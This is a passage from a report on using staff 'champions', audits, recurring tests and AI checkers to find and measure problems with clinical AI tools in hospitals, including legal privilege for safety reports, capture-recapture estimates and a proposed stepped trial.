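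In *McGehee v. Farber* (2026), the North Carolina Court of Appeals went further and held that a safety report wasn't privileged even though the hospital had later sent it to its PSO. Staff had written the report about a man who died the day after the hospital discharged him with a tear in his aorta. The court reasoned that the hospital used such reports for several internal purposes, including routine quality improvement, and hadn't shown that it created this one for the PSO.

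The physicians have asked the state's supreme court to review that decision. NC Chamber's *Legal Sidebar* (2026), from a business group that supports them, calls the ruling inconsistent with other courts' rulings and cites a 2024 federal appeals decision that rejected a "sole purpose" test. It warns that healthcare providers will have to limit their internal use of safety reports or risk losing the privilege. Pennsylvania's Superior Court has also read the Act broadly, holding that deliberations and analysis can be privileged even if the hospital never sends them to a PSO, according to National Law Review. But the Kentucky ruling shows that a same-day report can lose protection for a different reason, so a win in North Carolina wouldn't protect these reports everywhere.

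The model charter adds to the problem by sending the champion's record to her manager and the AI governance office as well as the safety department. A court that reasons as North Carolina's did could treat this as ordinary operational use. The hospital should keep fast reporting but ask its lawyers, before the first report arrives, which documents belong inside the patient safety evaluation system, and keep the later analysis there. Entries in an issue repository outside that system are probably unprotected, and so is the notice to the vendor. The technical owner should write that notice from the tool's logs, because the law tightly limits who may see protected analysis. A report to ECRI's network is confidential, but ECRI runs the network separately from its PSO, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the same privilege applies.

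Privilege covers the hospital's process and doesn't protect staff from their employer. The University of California guide describes a "drop-out" provision that lets a hospital remove a report from protection if the report hasn't yet gone to the PSO. In the guide's example, someone who didn't follow policy makes a medication error, and the hospital could then use the report to discipline them. A champion needs to know this before promising a colleague anything. The hospital could agree in writing not to use the provision against anyone who reports an AI problem in good faith.

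Champions should write their first record as if the patient's lawyer will read it. It should list times, outputs and actions, and leave out guesses about fault. In the surgical ward case, most of the record is available from the chart and the logs anyway. The exception is the nurse's remark that a low score settles the question "most nights". A lawyer would want that remark most, but the champion was right to include it because it gave the analyst a reason to look for the other 21 patients.

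## Checking whether the channel works

One good outcome, the repaired score on the surgical ward, doesn't show that champions are worth the time they spend. The number of reports champions file is the easiest figure for a hospital to produce, but it is close to useless for judging this.

### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports equals the number of problems multiplied by the share that staff report. If a ward goes from 10 reports a month to 20, the tool may be failing twice as often, or the channel may be working better, with staff reporting 20% of the tool's failures instead of 10%.

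Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined 5.9 million incident reports from acute hospitals in England. They found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate or its patients' satisfaction. Reporting rates were weakly correlated with how staff said their hospital treated people who report. Rates were higher where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and told them what had changed as a result (0.20), and lower where staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18).

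The total also rose from about 67,000 reports in 2003–2005 to more than a million a year by 2013, as more English hospitals started using the system. The hospitals had plainly not become that much more dangerous. Howell and colleagues advised against judging a hospital's safety by its reporting rate.

The same thing can happen within months. In *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Patient Safety Event Reporting by Residents*, reports from resident physicians rose from 15 to 29 a month after a four-month effort to encourage reporting. Reports fell in April 2020, when COVID-19 briefly took residents out of clinical care. Dividing reports by the number of times staff used a tool, as Duke does, corrects for changes in use but not for changes in willingness to report.

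### Five better measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Champions' share of first finds | Confirmed problems that a champion reported before anyone else, divided by all confirmed problems | Leaves out problems that nobody found |
| Time to a decision | Days from when someone first saw the problem to when someone with authority decided what to do | Looks short if it leaves out reports that are still waiting |
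| Reporters who got an answer | Reporters who say they heard the outcome, divided by all reporters asked | Looks better if the hospital counts replies sent instead of asking people |
| Silent units and shifts | Units and shifts with no reports in a quarter | Small units can be silent by chance |
| Reports that led to a change | Reports followed by a change that someone can check, divided by all reports with a decision | Rises if champions hold back uncertain concerns |

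To calculate the share of problems that champions noticed first, the hospital needs a field in its issue repository for who first noticed each one. It should split the result by type of problem. The hospital shouldn't expect champions to find gradual losses of accuracy, but if audits and patient complaints keep revealing misread scores before champions do, something is wrong with the channel.

The time to a decision should count from when someone first noticed the problem, even though that date is often a guess. In the invented surgical ward case, the committee chair paused the score only about 30 hours after the champion's report, but staff had been skipping reviews after low scores for up to 24 days.

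A median time to decision that counts only closed reports can make a committee look faster than it is. Suppose a committee has decided six reports in a median of 8 days and left four others open for three months. The share of all reports decided within two weeks, which is at most 60%, describes this committee more fairly because it includes the four open reports.

A lack of reports is informative only where reports were likely. If a ward averages three reports a quarter, it would file none in about 5% of quarters by chance (e⁻³), so a quarter with no reports is a good reason to visit. A night shift that averages one report a quarter would file none in 37% of quarters, and three such quarters in a row would be about as unlikely as one on the busier ward.

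The share of reports that lead to a change has no correct value. If it is near zero, staff will conclude that reporting is pointless. If it is near 100%, champions are probably sending only the concerns they can already prove, and some of the concerns they leave out will be real.

### Estimating the problems nobody found

All five measures depend on problems that somebody noticed. Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates how many problems went unnoticed. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and fishes again. If 60% of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about 60% of the fish in the lake.

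In this invented example, a hospital's champions log 30 distinct problems with AI tools in one quarter. Auditors who haven't seen the log check charts and interview staff about the same quarter. They find 20 problems, of which the champions had logged 12. The champions therefore caught 60% of the audit's problems (12 of 20). If they also caught 60% of all problems, the total is:

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

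The two lists together contain 38 distinct problems (30 + 20 − 12), so about 12 more remain undiscovered.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a small-sample version of the formula, which here gives (31 × 21) / 13 − 1, or about 49. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 37 to 61. The hospital already knows of 38 problems, so the total can't be lower than that, and the champions' share could be from about half to nearly four-fifths.

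The estimate also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a problem is no more likely to be on the audit's list because it is on the champions' list. This is rarely true, because some problems are easy for everyone to see. Suppose the hospital really has 70 problems:

| | Number | Champions find | Audit finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
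| Hidden problems | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The totals for the two lists are the same as before, so the formula still estimates that there are 50 problems and that the champions have caught 60% of them. They have actually caught 30 of 70, or 43%. The overlap consists mostly of obvious problems, so both lists look more complete than they are. Lists in public health often overlap in this way, which makes the method underestimate the total, according to *On the estimation of population size* (2017).

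Lists can also overlap too little. A champion may hear about a misreading that no chart recorded, while an auditor may find an omission that no one on the ward noticed. A Dutch study of 14 hospitals, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records*, found adverse events in the records of 441 patients and found reports, complaints or claims about 348 patients. Only 16 patients were in both groups. From these figures, the formula would estimate nearly 9,600 affected patients, but that estimate is meaningless because the two sources mostly recorded different kinds of problems. The invented audit therefore includes interviews as well as charts.

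Someone must also decide when two entries describe the same problem. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that software engineers also rely on human judgement for this when they use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. If the hospital's analyst fails to match three of the 12 shared problems, the estimated total rises from 50 to 67.

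A third list helps because the hospital can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent of each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. The third could be a list of problems that an analyst finds in the usage logs. With only two lists, it is safest to assume that champions caught at most about 60% of the kinds of problem that both they and the auditors could see.

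### Signs of failure

| Failure | Sign | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No reports from a unit that uses several AI tools | Whether staff can name their champion |
| Only praise | Champions pass on compliments and no faults | Whether an audit finds faults, and whether the champion helped launch the tool |
| One champion does all the work | One of five champions files more than half the reports | Whether the other four still get their protected hours |
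| Backlog at the committee | The number of open reports rises every month | Which decisions the tool's owners could make themselves |
| Flood of trivial complaints | Nuisance reports rise, but confirmed problems don't | Whether most of them describe the same annoyance |
| Collapse after a departure | Reports stop within weeks of a champion leaving | Whether anyone was ready to take over |

Praise is the hardest of these to interpret because it can be deserved. Shah and colleagues reported that the share of positive comments rose from 14% to 45% as Canvas Medical fixed faults in its scribe. But user satisfaction is weak evidence that the notes are good. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), who work at Suki, compared clinicians' ratings of 1,446 notes from the company's scribe with the defects that automated checks found. Notes with more defects tended to get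 lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.15.

A backlog can build quickly. If champions send 20 reports a month that need a committee decision and the committee can decide 15, then 30 will be waiting after six months, and a new report will wait two months for a decision. Appointing more champions would add reports and lengthen the wait.

When staff send trivial complaints, the AI governance office can merge the duplicates. Telling staff to report less is a mistake because they will also stop sending the complaints that matter. Forty complaints about one pop-up can be treated as a single problem, but that many may mean staff have begun to dismiss the pop-up without reading it.

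### When the champion leaves

A channel can disappear when one person leaves. *Enablers and Inhibitors to Implementing Tobacco Cessation Interventions within Homeless-Serving Agencies* describes two agencies whose champions left a stop-smoking programme and were not immediately replaced. The programme stalled for several months at one agency and ended at the other. Staff on English mental health wards described similar problems in *Barriers and enablers to implementation of the therapeutic engagement questionnaire*.

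In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, a 2026 viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, Tian, Zhao and colleagues made this a general argument about clinical AI. They wrote that many projects never get past the pilot stage because they depend on "temporary resources or individual champions" rather than lasting arrangements. They proposed a permanent owner with a formal mandate and the authority to make decisions.

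This account draws on 18 months at a large teaching hospital in Hebei, China, which gave this job to a new medical AI laboratory. One of its tools, which questions patients before they see a doctor, stayed in use for more than 12 months and recorded over 24,000 interactions. The hospital had to suspend another tool for a time because nobody had decided who could approve updates to its model, which even a committed champion could not have settled. The evidence comes from one hospital and is described mostly by people who work there, and continued use of a tool doesn't show that patients benefit from it.

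Tian and colleagues seem to use "champions" to mean people whose personal drive keeps a project going. Their argument is much weaker against a funded post with protected hours, a written reporting line and a successor, because such a post is itself a lasting arrangement. *Barriers and facilitators to development and implementation*, a study of dementia care in rural clinics, supports the distinction. The clinics had champions and supportive leaders, but nobody was formally appointed to lead the work, and team members couldn't add that role to their regular duties.

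Funding doesn't make a post permanent, though. A hospital can cut a champion's hours in a bad year more easily than it can close a department. In the review *Champions to enhance implementation of clinical and community-based interventions in cancer*, 74% of the studies didn't describe any effort to sustain the work. Having several champions with overlapping terms is probably the best protection. In one primary care project described in *Champions as catalysts for change*, a champion left and her replacement knew less, but the remaining champions helped the newcomer keep the work going.

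A hospital can test its feedback channel by asking who would receive a nurse's concern next Monday if the champion resigned today. If the nurse already knows that person's name, the channel would probably survive the resignation.

### Tests, audits and AI checkers

Champions are an expensive way to find problems. If five champions on a single ward each spend two hours a week, together they use 130 clinician hours in a quarter. Hospitals have at least three other uses for that time and money.

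**Recurring tests** give a tool made-up cases with known answers. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the Leapfrog test, which MedStar is using as its model. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live record system. Prescribers place safe and unsafe test orders for these patients and record any warnings they see. The hospital gets its score immediately. Each hospital's test is slightly different, to prevent cheating. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. To pass, a hospital's system must warn prescribers about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, according to the Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026).

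Co and colleagues also showed why a hospital can't rely on the vendor's own test. One company's drug database scored 94% with every warning switched on. Hospitals that used it averaged 61% to 69% between 2017 and 2019, and in 2018 their scores ranged from 24% to 100%. The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation, so local settings were the likely cause. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the database.

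The Leapfrog test records whether a warning appears but not whether the prescriber heeds it. A version for AI drafts could measure both if clinicians had to edit drafts with planted errors, as in MedStar's simulation. It still wouldn't reveal that a maternity unit had started using a sepsis score, because nobody would have written a test case for that.

Most of the cost is in building the test. Canvas Medical needed 919 clinician hours to write scoring criteria for its 823 cases, then spent about $3,600 on computing for each new version of the scribe. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a set of criteria at $29.50 if a clinician writes it and $0.02 if an AI model does. Their figures work out to about $100 per clinician hour, so the 919 hours were worth roughly $92,000. A single hospital is unlikely to spend that on one tool, but a vendor or a group of hospitals could.

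**Scheduled chart audits** take less time. Canvas Medical's clinicians took about 18 minutes to review a case and write criteria for it. At that pace, an audit of 50 charts takes 15 hours, about a ninth of the hours the five champions use in a quarter.

An audit's result depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models look for errors in the resulting 565 notes. Under a strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure. When the same model was given the same evidence but a more lenient instruction about what to accept as an error, the share of suspected errors it verified rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

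Clinicians who checked samples without knowing the verdicts upheld 32 of 33 verified failures. One of them, a physician on the research team, also reviewed nine errors that the strict standard had rejected and thought all nine were genuine. A hospital that audits every quarter therefore needs to write down its standard and keep it fixed. Otherwise, a change of reviewer could be mistaken for a sudden change in the tool.

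AI checkers can read every note. Gupta and colleagues put the cost of checking for text in the wrong section at $5.90 per 1,000 notes with one broad question and $24.71 with four narrow ones. Their checks had a median recall of 0.95 on defects that the researchers had planted. But they found only 13% of the misplaced text that clinicians had marked, and only 24% of what they flagged matched the clinicians' marks. Planted errors are more clear-cut than real ones, so any checker's score on them will probably overstate how well it finds real errors.

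AI judges are also weak at detecting omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' paper. Asking the judge about each fact from the conversation separately catches many of the missing facts, but not those that the note partly restates elsewhere.

AI checkers also need to see both what the tool did and its answer. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted one fault in each of 416 runs of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a test record system. Six AI judges then assessed the faulty runs and the correct originals.

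When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't pick out faults that left the answer unchanged, such as a skipped laboratory check. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it got back, false alarms fell to 7%, and they flagged runs with such faults 81 percentage points more often than the original runs. Adding a rule-based checker raised detection to 97% of all planted faults. That figure probably overstates performance, because the checker's rules covered most of the kinds of fault Ghafouri planted.

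Even a 7% false alarm rate creates a lot of work when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs are faulty, a judge this good would flag about 9 of them, along with 69 correct runs. A clinician would have to read all 78 flagged runs to find the 9 faulty ones.

| Method | Finds best | Tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions | Misreadings, workarounds and unapproved use | Slow loss of accuracy | 130 clinician hours a quarter for a ward with five champions |
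| Recurring tests | Faults after an update, poor local settings | Uses that nobody foresaw | 919 clinician hours to build for one scribe, then about $3,600 per version |
| Chart audits | Omissions, wrong outputs that staff accepted | Misreadings that leave no trace | About 15 clinician hours for 50 charts |
| AI checkers | Written errors across thousands of notes | Many omissions, and what the reader concluded | $5.90 to $24.71 per 1,000 notes for one type of error, plus time to review flags |

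These costs come from different tools and settings, so they allow only a rough comparison. A ward's champions also watch every tool used there, while each test covers one tool. But if a hospital's champions mainly report typing errors in notes, an AI checker could do the same for a few dollars.

### What a small hospital can do

Most hospitals lack the trained staff and infrastructure to govern AI well, and small ones find it hardest, according to the review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. A 40-bed hospital can't staff the full scheme and shouldn't try to. IHI's *AI Governance*, which draws on ten healthcare organisations, recommends keeping a current list of tools and a clear path for reporting harm, and warns against evaluating tools too much or too little. *From Principles to Practice* describes a framework that adjusts oversight to an organisation's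 digital maturity.

A reasonable minimum would be:

- a list of every AI tool in use, which someone updates twice a year
- one champion with a paid hour a week, and a deputy who knows the job
- an AI box on the existing safety report form
- one question about AI at a huddle each week
- a review of 20 charts every quarter by a clinician from a neighbouring hospital, in exchange for the same service

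The champion's work and the chart review together take about 19 hours a quarter. Twenty charts will reveal only common faults, because even if all 20 are clean, the true fault rate could still be as high as 14%. Small hospitals that use the same scribe could pool their charts and share a clinical reviewer, which fits Tian and colleagues' suggestion of regional arrangements for places with fewer resources.

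Such a hospital should skip capture-recapture. If its champion logs six problems, the audit finds four, and two are on both lists, the estimated total is 12. One more match would cut the estimate to 8, and one fewer would raise it to 24. The hospital would do better to record when someone first saw each problem, when someone made a decision about it, and whether the reporter heard back. With six problems a quarter, this record fits on one page.

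### A study that could settle the matter

No one has tested whether AI champions find problems a hospital would otherwise miss. Tian and colleagues observed that studies of AI governance rarely measure what happens to patients and called for long-term comparisons and cost studies.

The closest precedent is a French trial in primary care, *A multifaceted risk management program to improve the reporting rate*. Researchers randomised 35 facilities and, in 17 of them, had staff name a risk management adviser, offered online training and asked for meetings to analyse incidents. These facilities reported incidents at 2.7 times the rate of the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 11.0, so the difference could easily be chance. Only seven of the 17 carried out the whole programme, and six held no meetings. The trial measured the reporting rate, so even a clear increase would not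 have shown whether care was safer.

A better trial would introduce champions in steps. For example, 20 hospital units could start without champions. Every two months, four more units, chosen by lottery, would appoint them, so that all 20 have them by the end of a year. Each unit could then be compared with itself before and after the change. Units still waiting would show which changes would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a software update.

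Outside auditors would examine each unit in each two-month period, using charts, logs and interviews. Staff will mention their champion in interviews, so a separate panel should decide which problems are real, using written descriptions that don't reveal whether the unit had a champion. The panel needs a fixed written standard because Fox and colleagues' results changed considerably when only the instruction changed.

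The main outcome should be the share of confirmed problems that someone with the authority to act already knew about. If this share is 30% without champions and 50% with them, a trial would need about 90 confirmed problems in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because problems on the same unit resemble each other, the number needed rises to perhaps 135. If the auditors confirm three problems per unit in each period, the year would yield 180 problems with champions and 180 without. That leaves some margin for changes over time, though a statistician should check the calculation before the trial starts.

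If a champion's report led to a repair across the hospital, the waiting units would benefit too, and the trial would understate the champions' effect. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this but cost much more. The trial would also be too small to detect a reduction in deaths or serious injuries, so it should at least count how many patients each problem affected before someone fixed it.

A second comparison, in which some units get champions and others spend the same 10 hours a week on extra chart audits, would be more useful to a hospital with a fixed budget. If the audits found as many misreadings and unapproved uses as the champions did, the hospital should pay for audits instead.
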